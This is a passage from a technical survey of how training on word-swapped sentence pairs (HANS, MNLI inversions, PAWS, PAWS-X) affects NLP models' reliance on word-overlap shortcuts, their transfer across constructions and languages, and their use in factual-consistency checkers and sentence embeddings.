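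| Opposite shortcut | To reject a pair because its words match | More non-entailed hypotheses right, but more entailed ones wrong |

Experiments between 2019 and 2024 showed signs of all three, sometimes in a single model. Accuracy on non-entailed examples alone can be misleading because of the opposite shortcut. Several tables below therefore also give the separation used earlier, which is the sum of the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed examples, minus 100.

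### Inverted sentences from MNLI

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. The "representational inadequacy hypothesis" is that pre-training did not give BERT the grammatical information it needs. The "missed connection hypothesis" is that BERT has this information, but MNLI contains too few relevant examples to teach BERT that inference depends on it.

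The two hypotheses predict different results from adding a few examples of one construction to the training data. If BERT only needs to learn that grammar matters, a few examples should be enough, and the improvement should extend to other constructions. If BERT lacks the grammatical knowledge itself, it will need many examples of each construction, and training on one will do little for the others.

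To make the examples, Min and colleagues searched MNLI for sentences with a subject, a verb and a single object, leaving out pronouns and the verbs "be" and "have". A program then swapped the subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The most successful version used the original sentence as the premise and the inverted one as the hypothesis, with the label "neutral".

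Nobody checked the results by hand, so some are odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage") and some, with reciprocal verbs such as "meet", have doubtful labels. The team added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. For comparison, they used the 100 ordinary training runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen. These are the average accuracies on the non-entailed HANS examples whose words overlap:

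| Construction | No added pairs (%) | 101 pairs (%) | 405 pairs (%) | 1,215 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All five | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. The perfect score on subject-object swaps is the least surprising, since the added pairs have the same basic structure with different vocabulary. The other rows show transfer. Accuracy on relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, although none of the added pairs was made to teach them. A set of 405 pairs is only about 0.1% the size of MNLI, far too few to teach a model the grammar of relative clauses and prepositional phrases from scratch. Min and colleagues therefore concluded that BERT already had this information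 and learned to use it from the added pairs, as the missed connection hypothesis predicts.

They also tested a simpler explanation, that the added pairs might help just by weakening the link between matching words and entailment, whatever the order of the words. They took MNLI pairs, shuffled the words within each sentence and gave each pair a random label. With these pairs, BERT scored 26%, 19% and 35% for the three set sizes, no real improvement on 28%. Grammatical sentences seem to be necessary, although shuffled text is so unlike normal text that BERT may have learned to treat it separately.

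Scores were lower, at 7%, 40% and 44%, when Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise and inverted only its hypothesis. An MNLI premise and its hypothesis often each contain words the other lacks, so these pairs probably contradict the overlap heuristic less directly.

### The cost on entailed examples

The inverted pairs also made BERT reject hypotheses that it had previously accepted correctly. HANS has entailed examples for four of the constructions above, which allows a comparison of both kinds before and after the addition of 1,215 pairs:

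| Construction | Entailed, before and after (%) | Not entailed, before and after (%) | Separation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100, 86 | 41, 89 | 41, 75 |
| Relative clause | 99, 89 | 33, 83 | 32, 72 |
| Conjunction | 83, 66 | 45, 81 | 28, 47 |
| Passive | 100, 67 | 1, 13 | 1, −20 |
| All with overlapping words | 96, 77 | 28, 73 | 24, 50 |

Overall, the separation doubled, so BERT became better at telling the two kinds apart. But only part of the rise from 28% to 73% comes from this improvement, because BERT also answered "entailment" less often.

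BERT became worse than chance on passives. It answered "entailment" for 67% of the hypotheses that follow from the premise and for 87% of those that do not. Min and colleagues suggest that pre-training gave BERT only a weak representation of passives, so the representational inadequacy hypothesis may be right for this construction. That would explain similar rates for the two kinds of hypothesis, but not a higher rate for those that do not follow.

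A narrower rule would explain both the successes and the failure, if BERT had learned it: answer "not entailment" whenever the noun before the verb in the hypothesis comes after that verb in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for swaps such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", and for the published HANS examples with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. For instance, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", and "the presidents" moves from after the verb to before it.

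The rule gives the wrong answer for passives, whether or not the first sentence entails the second. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but the rule predicts no entailment because the tourists have moved in front of the verb. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", but the rule predicts entailment because neither noun has moved. BERT's answers lean toward these errors. It cannot have followed the rule strictly, or it would have scored 0% on both kinds of passive, and Min and colleagues did not test whether it used the rule. Still, the pattern suggests that BERT learned to use a noun's position relative to the verb without always taking the verb's form into account.

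Min and colleagues also turned MNLI sentences into passives, some with the roles preserved and some with them reversed. After training with 1,215 of these added, BERT still got only 1% of the non-entailed HANS passives right. One possible reason is that the added pairs have the passive in the hypothesis, while HANS has it in the premise.

Mixing inversions with passives may work better than using inversions alone. With 405 mixed pairs, BERT correctly classified 64% of the non-entailed examples with overlapping words and 92% of the entailed ones, a separation of 56. With 405 inversions, the figures were 71% and 77%, a separation of 48. Min and colleagues describe inversion alone as more effective, which is true only of the non-entailed examples. The mixed set had only five training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

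The inverted pairs helped little with the two narrower HANS heuristics, which concern hypotheses copied from the premise without reordering. When the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 5% to 23%, but accuracy on entailed ones fell from 99% to 85%, so the separation rose only from 4 to 8. When the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, the separation rose from 12 to 15. The clearest gain was in accuracy on sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail "The managers heard the secretary". It rose from 2% to 50%.

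### Withholding constructions from HANS

To rule out memorisation, McCoy and colleagues split the 30 HANS templates into five groups of six. They repeated the training five times, each time leaving out a different group and testing the models only on that group.

Averaged over all 30 templates, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 12% with MNLI alone to 56%, while its accuracy on entailed examples fell from 98% to 73%. The separation rose from about 10 to 28, compared with 100 when BERT trains on every template. By this measure, only about a fifth of the improvement carried over to templates that BERT had not seen.

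The average hides very different results. In six cases, McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed and the non-entailed version of a construction at the same time:

| Construction left out | Entailed, MNLI only and with other templates (%) | Not entailed, MNLI only and with other templates (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100, 100 | 25, 97 | 25, 97 |
| Relative clause | 99, 100 | 18, 84 | 17, 84 |
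| Adverb ("certainly", "probably") | 100, 96 | 8, 84 | 8, 80 |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered that", "said that") | 99, 43 | 22, 98 | 21, 41 |
| Main clause beside an "although" or "unless" clause | 100, 97 | 0, 17 | 0, 14 |
| Clause introduced by "because" or "unless" | 100, 3 | 50, 100 | 50, 3 |

Transfer to prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs is impressive. In the adverb case, the templates left in the training data did not teach the difference between "certainly" and "probably", so BERT must have learned the difference beforehand and learned to apply it from those other templates. This again fits the missed connection hypothesis.

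The last row shows the opposite shortcut. "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran", but the same kind of sentence with "unless" does not entail its first clause. With MNLI alone, BERT told these apart half the time. After training on the other templates, it rejected nearly all of them. This may be due to one of those templates, which contains sentences such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived". Its hypothesis takes its words from just after the opening "before" and is always false, so BERT could have learned to reject any hypothesis taken from just after such a word.

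When BERT's training data included passives with only one label, the model gave that label to every passive. When the data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. When the data included only entailed passives, accuracy on non-entailed ones stayed at 0%. McCoy and colleagues point out that the withheld passives are harder than most other withheld templates, because the training data contains similar examples with the opposite label. But any training set that includes a construction with only one label creates the same situation.

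A model needs a suitable design to transfer what it has learned, and pre-training seems to help. ESIM and SPINN matched BERT's perfect score on subject-object swaps when these were left out of training, while DA, which ignores word order, scored 1%. But on the non-entailed relative clauses, ESIM scored 4% and SPINN 2%, compared with BERT's 84%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

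### Comparisons and longer sentences

All the HANS templates share a small vocabulary and a plain style. For a test further from the training data, McCoy and colleagues used the comparison sentences of Dasgupta and colleagues, which have the form "X is more cheerful than Z". HANS contains no comparisons, and many of the comparison sentences are less plausible than those in HANS.

| Training of BERT | Short, not entailed (%) | Long, not entailed (%) |
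|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 28 | 26 |
| MNLI and HANS-like examples | 73 | 33 |

BERT labelled all the entailed comparisons correctly before and after this training, so none of the gain comes from a general reluctance to answer "entailment". The 45-point rise on short sentences is therefore among the best evidence that training on one set of constructions can teach a model something about word order in others. The effect is limited, since the rise on long sentences was only seven points. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the gain was smaller there because most HANS sentences are short.

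Other experiments support this suspicion. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) varied the length and complexity of the training and test sentences separately. They used verbs such as "lend", which allow two word orders. For example, the premise that the allies promised to lend Italy some of their land entails the hypothesis that they promised to lend some of their land to Italy, but contradicts the hypothesis that they promised "to lend Italy". As in HANS, every word of the false hypothesis occurs in the premise. After training on MNLI alone, BERT correctly labelled over 99% of the entailed hypotheses but only 2% of the contradictions.

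Adding up to 4,000 examples raised BERT's accuracy on the contradictions to about 90%. The researchers then divided the premises into simple ones, with fewer than 16 words and the verb near the top of the parse tree, and complex ones, with more than 25 words and the verb deeply embedded. BERT did well on simple test sentences after training on either kind, but it did worse on complex test sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. Changing the verb made little difference. BERT could apply what it had learned about "lend" more easily to a different verb in the same sentence structure than to "lend" in a more complicated sentence.

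The test could make the transfer to new verbs look better than it is, because only the false hypotheses lack the thing being lent. A model might recognise them by their abrupt ending without comparing them with the premise.

A second experiment by Rozen and colleagues involved numbers rather than word order. The sentences contained phrases such as "more than 7 years", and the hypothesis changed only the number or the words before it. With enough training examples, BERT did very well on new sentences. But when it had trained on numbers from 30 to 49, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70%, even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues think that it mostly memorised which pairs of numbers go with which answer. An ordinary inoculation test, with the same range of numbers in the training and test sets, would have made it look as if BERT had learned to compare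 numbers.

### From Quora to Wikipedia and back

PAWS makes it possible to test transfer between two kinds of natural text, because it contains both Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, the small convolutional model, on different combinations and measured the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Training data | Quora part of PAWS (%) | Wikipedia part of PAWS (%) |
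|---|---|---|
| QQP | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and Quora swaps | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP, PAWS-Wiki and further Wikipedia swaps | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| QQP and both parts | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| QQP, both parts and further Wikipedia swaps | 89.9 | 93.8 |

Training on Quora swaps raised DIIN's score on Wikipedia pairs from 46.0%, near the 44% or so expected from random ranking, to 70.5%. That is about halfway to the 92.9% it reached when trained on Wikipedia pairs. Unfamiliar text may not be the only reason for the remaining gap, because the Wikipedia training set is about four times as large as the Quora one. In the other direction, training on PAWS-Wiki closed a little over half of the gap on Quora, where random ranking would score about 30%.

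The result on Quora is stronger evidence than the Wikipedia scores because every pair in the Quora part is a swap, so recognising swaps does not improve a model's score. DIIN scored 58.5% on Quora after training on PAWS-Wiki, which means it had learned something about which swaps change the meaning. Some of this may have come from the words alone, since DecAtt, which ignores word order, reached 51.1% after training on the Quora swaps.

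Training on the additional Wikipedia swaps from PAWS-Wiki-Swap barely changed the score on Wikipedia but added 12 points on Quora. One likely reason is that these swaps resemble the Quora data more closely, since a model has to tell swaps that preserve the meaning from swaps that change it to classify them correctly.

Even so, the same program produced both parts of PAWS by rearranging words according to the same rules, so the experiment changes the topics and style much more than the constructions. Zhang and colleagues give one example from outside PAWS, a sentence pair from a 2008 study of word meaning. One sentence describes an office worker who drinks, and the other uses the same words to describe a manager who hits a worker with a bottle. BERT called them paraphrases after training on QQP alone and non-paraphrases after training on both QQP and PAWS. One pair is weak evidence of transfer,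 especially since most of the Quora swaps that BERT trained on are non-paraphrases.

### When counterexamples lead to another shortcut

The experiments so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why training transfers in one case and not in another. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied the question with a fully controlled artificial task. A small recurrent network reads a sequence of ten numbers and outputs 1 or 0. The correct output depends on what they call the strong feature, such as whether the first number equals the last. In the original training data, the number 2 appears in exactly the sequences that have the strong feature, so the network can succeed by looking for a 2, the weak feature.

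In NLI, word overlap plays the part of the number 2, and the grammar and meaning of the sentences play the part of the strong feature. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample:

| Counterexample | In the artificial task | In NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak feature only | A 2, but no strong feature (answer 0) | The words match, but the hypothesis does not follow |
| Strong feature only | The strong feature, but no 2 (answer 1) | The hypothesis follows, but uses different words |

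Templates and word swaps easily produce the first kind, and most work on augmentation has used it. The second kind usually requires people to write new sentences.

Across 1,191 trained networks, adding weak-only examples improved accuracy on other weak-only examples but had no detectable effect on strong-only ones. The networks stopped treating a 2 as proof that the answer was 1, but they did not necessarily learn what the answer does depend on. For the two hardest features, even 100,000 weak-only examples did not produce high accuracy on strong-only sequences, although the networks became perfect on all the other kinds, so testing only on weak-only examples would have missed the failure.

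The training helped more when the strong feature was easier to detect. Jha and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of bits needed to encode the right answers using a model as it learns the feature, with fewer bits meaning an easier feature. Detecting a 1 anywhere in the sequence took about 280 bits, while detecting two equal neighbours took about 250,000. For the easier feature, one weak-only example for every 10,000 ordinary ones was enough. For equal neighbours, the networks often stopped relying on the weak feature without learning to use the strong one properly, even with as many weak-only examples as ordinary ones.

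Small additions could also replace one crude rule with another. When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 strong-only examples, or 1% of the training data, the networks appeared to switch from "no 2 means 0" to "no 2 means 1". They started to use the strong feature only with more examples. With swapped pairs, the equivalent switch would be from "matching words mean entailment" to "matching words mean no entailment".

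Pre-training may explain why this result differs from that of Min and colleagues, who needed only 0.1% of additional data. BERT had already learned a great deal of grammar, so the strong feature was probably easy for it to detect in many constructions, whereas the artificial networks had no pre-training. On this reading, the missed connection hypothesis describes the easy features and the representational inadequacy hypothesis describes the hard ones. The same training set could then teach a model to use word order in relative clauses but give it a bad rule for passives. The comparison is limited because an equal pair of numbers is far simpler than a sentence's meaning.

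### Paraphrases that share few words

Swapped pairs offer little practice with sentences that mean the same but share few words. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, built a test for exactly this. They paid people to rewrite a sentence so that each version implied the other but the two looked as different as possible. The payment for each sentence was

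reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

in dollars, where m is 1 if the sentences imply each other and 0 if they do not, and b is a similarity score from a program called BLEURT. A score of 0 earned 25 cents, and a score of −1 nearly the full dollar. Participants made 5,007 attempts, and 53% of these met both conditions.

Nighojkar and Licato trained RoBERTa on TwitterPPDB, a collection of paraphrases from Twitter, and tested it on 1,261 of the new pairs. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, was 0.218. Adding 3,746 of the human-written pairs to its training data raised the coefficient to 0.440, and adding about 138,000 machine-written ones as well raised it to 0.525.

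These scores probably overstate how well RoBERTa learned to recognise paraphrases, because the sentence pairs were labelled by a larger RoBERTa model trained on NLI data rather than by people. That model classified "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!". Some of the improvement may come from learning to imitate the larger model, including its mistakes.

Nighojkar and Licato did not test a model trained on PAWS. The nearest evidence comes from Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, who fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the English PAWS-Wiki pairs and tested it on ten datasets. These are its results on eight of them:

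| Test set | Content | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | High-overlap pairs, 44% of them paraphrases | 15.2 |
| MRPC | Pairs mined from the web, 67% paraphrases | 33.4 |
| STS-H | Very similar sentences, 32% paraphrases | 54.1 |
| STS | Less similar sentences, no paraphrases | 46.6 |
| SICK | Less related sentences, no paraphrases | 37.0 |
| SNLI | Neutral and contradictory pairs, no paraphrases | 32.4 |
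| Annotation guidelines | Differently worded sentences, all paraphrases | 31.4 |
| Simplified texts | The same content at two reading levels, all paraphrases | 5.3 |

XLM-R did well on PAWS-X and badly on most of the other test sets. Its 33.4% on MRPC is barely better than the 33.0% it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase, and on STS-H it did worse than a coin toss. Its most common mistake, which PAWS is not designed to prevent, was to call pairs paraphrases when people had rated their similarity at most 3 out of 5. It did this for nearly half of the STS pairs.

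In the bottom two rows, XLM-R recognised 69% of the differently worded paraphrases from the annotation guidelines and 95% of the simplified sentences. These scores are weak evidence that it understood them, because a model that accepts so many unrelated or contradictory pairs would also accept most true paraphrases.

A likely explanation is that the sentences in PAWS's non-paraphrase pairs share all or nearly all their words, while pairs in which a word has been replaced are more often paraphrases. A model trained only on PAWS never learns that two sentences about different things are not paraphrases. It may even learn to treat a changed word as evidence of a paraphrase, a new shortcut that is the reverse of the overlap heuristic. Michail and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they report averaging several training runs because results varied considerably between them.

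The problem may come more from training only on swapped pairs than from the pairs themselves. When Zhang and colleagues mixed PAWS with QQP, which has many non-paraphrase pairs with different wording, DIIN's score on QQP stayed at about 95%.

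## Transfer to other text tasks and languages

Other tasks besides paraphrase identification depend on who did what to whom. For example, a program that checks a summary against an article should detect when the summary swaps the plaintiff and the defendant. If training on swapped pairs teaches a model to use word order in general, it should also help with these tasks and in other languages.

Measuring transfer properly requires three versions of the training data: one with the swapped pairs, one without them, and one with an equal number of ordinary pairs in their place. The third is needed because almost any extra sentence pairs might help a little. Tu and colleagues come closest to this design, but use only the first two versions.

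Zhang and colleagues' experiments only partly support their conclusion that training on PAWS makes models "more robust to real world examples". Adding PAWS to the training data barely changed scores on QQP, a paraphrase dataset of real questions. Apart from one sentence pair from a 2008 study, all the improvements were on PAWS itself, and the team tested no other task.

### Other languages

PAWS-X keeps the task the same and changes the language. Yang and colleagues used multilingual BERT, a single model pre-trained on text in 104 languages, and compared four ways of using the PAWS training pairs:

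| Test language | English training pairs only (%) | Same, with test pairs translated into English (%) | Training pairs translated into the test language (%) | Training pairs in all seven languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.5 | – | – | 93.8 |
| French | 85.2 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Spanish | 86.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| German | 82.2 | 88.4 | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Chinese | 75.8 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
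| Japanese | 70.5 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| Korean | 71.7 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 83.9 |

The first column of scores measures transfer to the other six languages, because BERT's labelled training pairs were all in English. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 55%. BERT scored about 39 points above that in English, 31 in French and Spanish, and 16 in Japanese, so roughly four-fifths of the gain carried over to French and Spanish, and two-fifths to Japanese.

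Yang and colleagues trained every model on PAWS, so they have no baseline trained without swapped pairs. A model trained on ordinary paraphrase data would probably have scored much lower, because Tu and colleagues report that BERT trained on QQP alone scores only 46.9% on the English Wikipedia pairs.

The scores show that BERT learned something that does not depend on English words, but this may not be a general use of word order. A model could do well on the English data just by detecting swaps, and some clues to a swap remain after translation. For example, a sentence that describes something unlikely in English still does so in Korean.

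Yang and colleagues say scores were lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean because their translation system handled these languages less well and because the languages differ more from English. The translation system cannot explain the gap in the first column, where the training pairs were the English originals and people translated the test pairs. Grammar is a more likely cause. Japanese and Korean usually put the verb last and mark subjects and objects with particles, so a rule about which noun comes before the verb would not carry over from English. Chinese word order is closer to English, and BERT did better in Chinese than in the other two. Multilingual BERT may also handle some languages better than others.

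Training on the same 49,401 sentence pairs in all seven languages reduced the gap between the three European and three Asian languages from about 12 points to 6. Models without BERT's pre-training benefited much less from the translated pairs. ESIM averaged 61.7% across the six languages and scored 54.2% in Korean, no better than always giving the same answer. The bag-of-words model averaged 52.7%.

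The best model answered 61.7% of the test pairs correctly in all seven languages. If its errors in different languages were independent, this figure would be about 41%, so some pairs are difficult whatever the language. On another 37% of the pairs, the model was right in some languages and wrong in others. Inconsistent translations of names caused some of these errors. The rest suggest that its ability to identify who did what still depended on the language.

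A stricter test compares sentences in two different languages, which share few words apart from names and numbers. *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification* (2024) uses PAWS-X both this way and within single languages. One of its English examples swaps the length and width of a leaf. If one sentence of such a pair were in German and the other in Japanese, the numbers would still match, but a model would have to work out which measurement each number belonged to.

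### From paraphrase to inference and back

Tu and colleagues trained models on both tasks at once to see whether the tasks help each other. The datasets share one pre-trained model, but each has its own final layer that turns the model's output into labels. Anything a model learns from PAWS can therefore affect its inferences only through the shared part.

For inference, the team trained on MNLI together with SNLI, QQP and about 60,000 pairs from PAWS. For paraphrase identification, they trained on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and the 30,000 HANS examples. The figures are averages over five training runs:

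| Model | Test set | One dataset (%) | Several datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT-base | PAWS, Quora part | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS, Quora part | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| BERT-base | PAWS, Wikipedia part | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS, Wikipedia part | 49.6 | 57.7 |

Only BERT improved on HANS. RoBERTa-large, like RoBERTa-base, did slightly worse with the additional datasets (75.7%, down from 77.1%). Both models improved on PAWS, but only RoBERTa's accuracy on the Wikipedia part (57.7%) beat always answering "not a paraphrase". Tu and colleagues report only accuracy, so some of the gain may come from models answering "paraphrase" less often.

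The team then removed the additional datasets one at a time and trained BERT again:

| Test set | Dataset removed | Examples removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | PAWS | 60,000 | −3.6 |
| HANS | QQP | 364,000 | −5.0 |
| HANS | SNLI | 549,000 | −1.3 |
| PAWS, Quora part | HANS | 30,000 | −0.6 |
| PAWS, Quora part | MNLI | 393,000 | −3.6 |
| PAWS, Quora part | SNLI | 549,000 | −1.7 |

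The first row is the most direct evidence that swapped paraphrase pairs help with inference, but it is weak. Scores varied so much between runs that the 95% confidence interval ranges from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 1. Tu and colleagues conclude that the challenge sets did not help much more than the ordinary ones, since removing QQP lowered scores more than removing PAWS.

The sizes of the datasets make this conclusion less certain. PAWS is about a sixth the size of QQP, so each PAWS pair may have contributed more. PAWS also seems to have helped more than SNLI, which is nine times larger. The team did not include a run with 60,000 ordinary paraphrase pairs in place of PAWS, which would show whether the word swaps made the difference.

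Almost all of BERT's improvement on HANS came from the part that tests overlapping words in any order, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on the part where the hypothesis copies a stretch of the premise, and by 2.8 points on the part where it copies a grammatical unit. We would expect this pattern if the benefit came from PAWS. However, 85% of the counterexamples already in MNLI are of the same any-order kind, so BERT might instead have learned more from those.

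Tu and colleagues favour the second explanation and tested it for paraphrase identification. When they removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words from QQP, BERT's accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, which undid most of the gain from the additional datasets. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered accuracy only to 44.3%. This suggests that the additional datasets help the model learn from the few counterexamples in the task's own data, rather than teaching it about swaps directly.

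When the team removed the 727 counterexamples from MNLI instead, accuracy fell to 44.3%, about the same as after removing random MNLI examples (45.0%). HANS apparently stayed in the training data, which weakens this test because HANS contains 15,000 non-entailed examples of its own. Removing HANS alone lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the team does not report removing both.

HANS may help so little partly because its sentences are much simpler. Tu and colleagues found that sentences average 9.2 words in HANS and 20.7 in PAWS. When they trained models directly on each dataset, all the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs. Accuracy also fell as PAWS sentences became longer and their grammar more complex.

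### Checking generated text

Summaries and chatbot replies can contradict the text they are based on, sometimes just by swapping two names. A factual-consistency checker compares the two texts and scores how well the source supports the output. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of checkers on 11 datasets, including 8,000 Wikipedia sentence pairs from PAWS. In one pair, Tommy Lee produces some music and Michael Beinhorn plays the drums, and the second sentence reverses their roles.

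A consistent summary need not be a paraphrase, since it can leave out details without contradicting its source. Honovich and colleagues still included PAWS because its non-paraphrases usually contradict each other. None of the checkers below was trained on PAWS. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a checker scores a random consistent pair above a random inconsistent one, so guessing scores 50%. The last column is the average over the eight summary and dialogue datasets.

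| Checker | Method | PAWS (%) | Summaries and dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Counts shared words | 51.1 | 65 |
| FactCC | BERT trained on summaries that a program had altered | 64.0 | 67 |
| BLEURT | BERT trained on human ratings of generated text | 68.3 | 72 |
| BERTScore | Compares word vectors that reflect each word's context | 77.5 | 71 |
| ANLI | A model with 11 billion parameters, trained on NLI | 86.4 | 81 |
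| SummaC | Applies an NLI model sentence by sentence | 88.2 | 81 |
| Q² | Generates questions and compares the answers from the two texts | 89.7 | 80 |

ANLI and SummaC score high on PAWS without training on any PAWS pairs, which is evidence that training on inference transfers to paraphrase. BERT failed on PAWS after training on QQP, but the two checkers differ from BERT in both size and training data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

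The three checkers that did best on PAWS also did best on summaries and dialogue, which suggests that PAWS tests an ability these tasks need. But this correlation cannot show that training on PAWS would improve a checker. One exception to the pattern is BERTScore, a common metric for generated text, which beat BLEURT by nine points on PAWS but was slightly worse on the other datasets. BERTScore may detect swaps partly because Honovich and colleagues used a version built on a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, an inference dataset.

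AlignScore, a factual-consistency checker that Yuheng Zha and others introduced in 2023, is trained partly on PAWS. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe its training data as 4.7 million examples from more than 30 datasets, covering inference, paraphrase, question answering and other tasks. In their tests, AlignScore scored 98.3% on PAWS and SummaC scored 88.2%.

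AlignScore achieved that ten-point lead on a kind of pair it had trained on. When Wang and colleagues left out PAWS and two fact-checking datasets to measure performance on less familiar data, AlignScore averaged 82.0% and SummaC 78.7%. Any of AlignScore's many training sets could have contributed to this smaller lead. Including PAWS shows that the developers expected swapped pairs to help, but the comparison does not measure whether they did.

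AlignScore also made mistakes with names despite its near-perfect score on PAWS. When the source text said that Napoleon married the Archduchess Marie Louise, AlignScore gave a claim about "Archduchess Mari Louze" 0.965 out of 1. On a test set of similarly altered names, its area under the ROC curve was only 64.3%. Evidently, training that includes swapped names does not necessarily teach a model to notice altered ones.

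Wang and colleagues also trained a checker of their own, on at most 20,000 examples from each dataset. They compared a version with about 40,000 constructed examples of changed names and numbers to a version without them. These examples replace words rather than swap them, but the comparison is the kind that PAWS lacks here:

| Test | Without constructed examples (%) | With constructed examples (%) |
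|---|---|---|
| Altered names | 64.0 | 84.8 |
| Altered numbers | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| TRUE, average | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| SummEdits, average | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Outputs of large language models, average | 71.9 | 73.2 |

The constructed examples helped greatly with altered names, but by no more than 1.3 points on average in the last three rows. The gain on SummaC, an older summary benchmark, was also small. Wang and colleagues report a rise from 86.0% to 87.6%, but their scores on its five datasets imply a starting average of 86.9%. These small gains might come partly from more training data, because nothing replaced the constructed examples in the version trained without them.

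### Sentence embeddings

A search engine cannot run a large model on every possible pair of query and document, so it usually computes an embedding of each text in advance, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Swapped pairs are harder in this setting because the model has to encode who did what in one sentence without seeing the other.

One of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on PAWS, a BiLSTM, encodes each sentence separately, as an embedding model does. Another, a modified version of DecAtt, also uses a BiLSTM but then compares individual words across the two sentences. When trained only on human-labelled Wikipedia pairs, the first model did slightly better than the second, but after pre-training on the automatically labelled pairs it was eight points behind. An embedding can therefore learn to separate many swapped sentences, but it may gain less from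 additional data than a model that compares the sentences directly.

Training a model to separate word-swapped pairs could also make ordinary search results worse. Someone booking a flight needs to distinguish "New York to Florida" from "Florida to New York", but both phrases are relevant to a search for articles about that route, and training might push their embeddings far apart. A fair test would therefore measure ordinary similarity and search as well as swapped pairs, and compare training on swapped non-paraphrases with training on an equal number of ordinary ones.

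Zhang and colleagues found that training on PAWS did not harm performance on QQP, but this result may not carry over to search. They report it for all their models but give figures only for BERT and DIIN, which both process the two sentences together. QQP also tests yes-or-no judgments on given pairs, whereas a search engine has to rank many texts.

### Repeated words in a multiple-choice task

Models can rely on matching words even when these do not predict the right answer in their training data. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues demonstrated this with SWAG in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020). In SWAG, a model reads a description of a scene and chooses the most plausible of four continuations. A model that used only word overlap scored 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing, but 65% on MNLI.

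The team made new test sets by replacing one wrong continuation with an altered copy of the description. For the largest set, with about 20,000 examples, a program swapped the subject and object, so that "Someone holds up a key" became "a key holds up someone". In the other sets, it replaced a verb with its opposite or one name with another. All the models had trained on ordinary SWAG examples:

| Model | Ordinary SWAG (%) | Subject and object swapped (%) | Opposite verb (%) | Different name (%) |
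|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.1 | 27.7 | 18.3 | 7.9 |
| XLNet | 80.2 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 17.1 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 49.1 | 31.7 | 24.1 |

Moosavi and colleagues state that performance fell below chance on these sets. BERT did score below chance on the changed verbs and names, but its 27.7% on the swaps is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The 53-point fall is still striking, because each question differs from the original in only one wrong answer.

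These errors may have little to do with word order. Even an exact copy of the description would be a poor continuation, because it adds nothing about what happens next. BERT also did worse when the program kept the word order and changed a verb or a name. It seems to have been biased towards any repetition of the description, perhaps because the wrong answers in its training data seldom contained any. Training on swapped paraphrase pairs might not correct this, since they teach a model whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, not whether one can follow the other.

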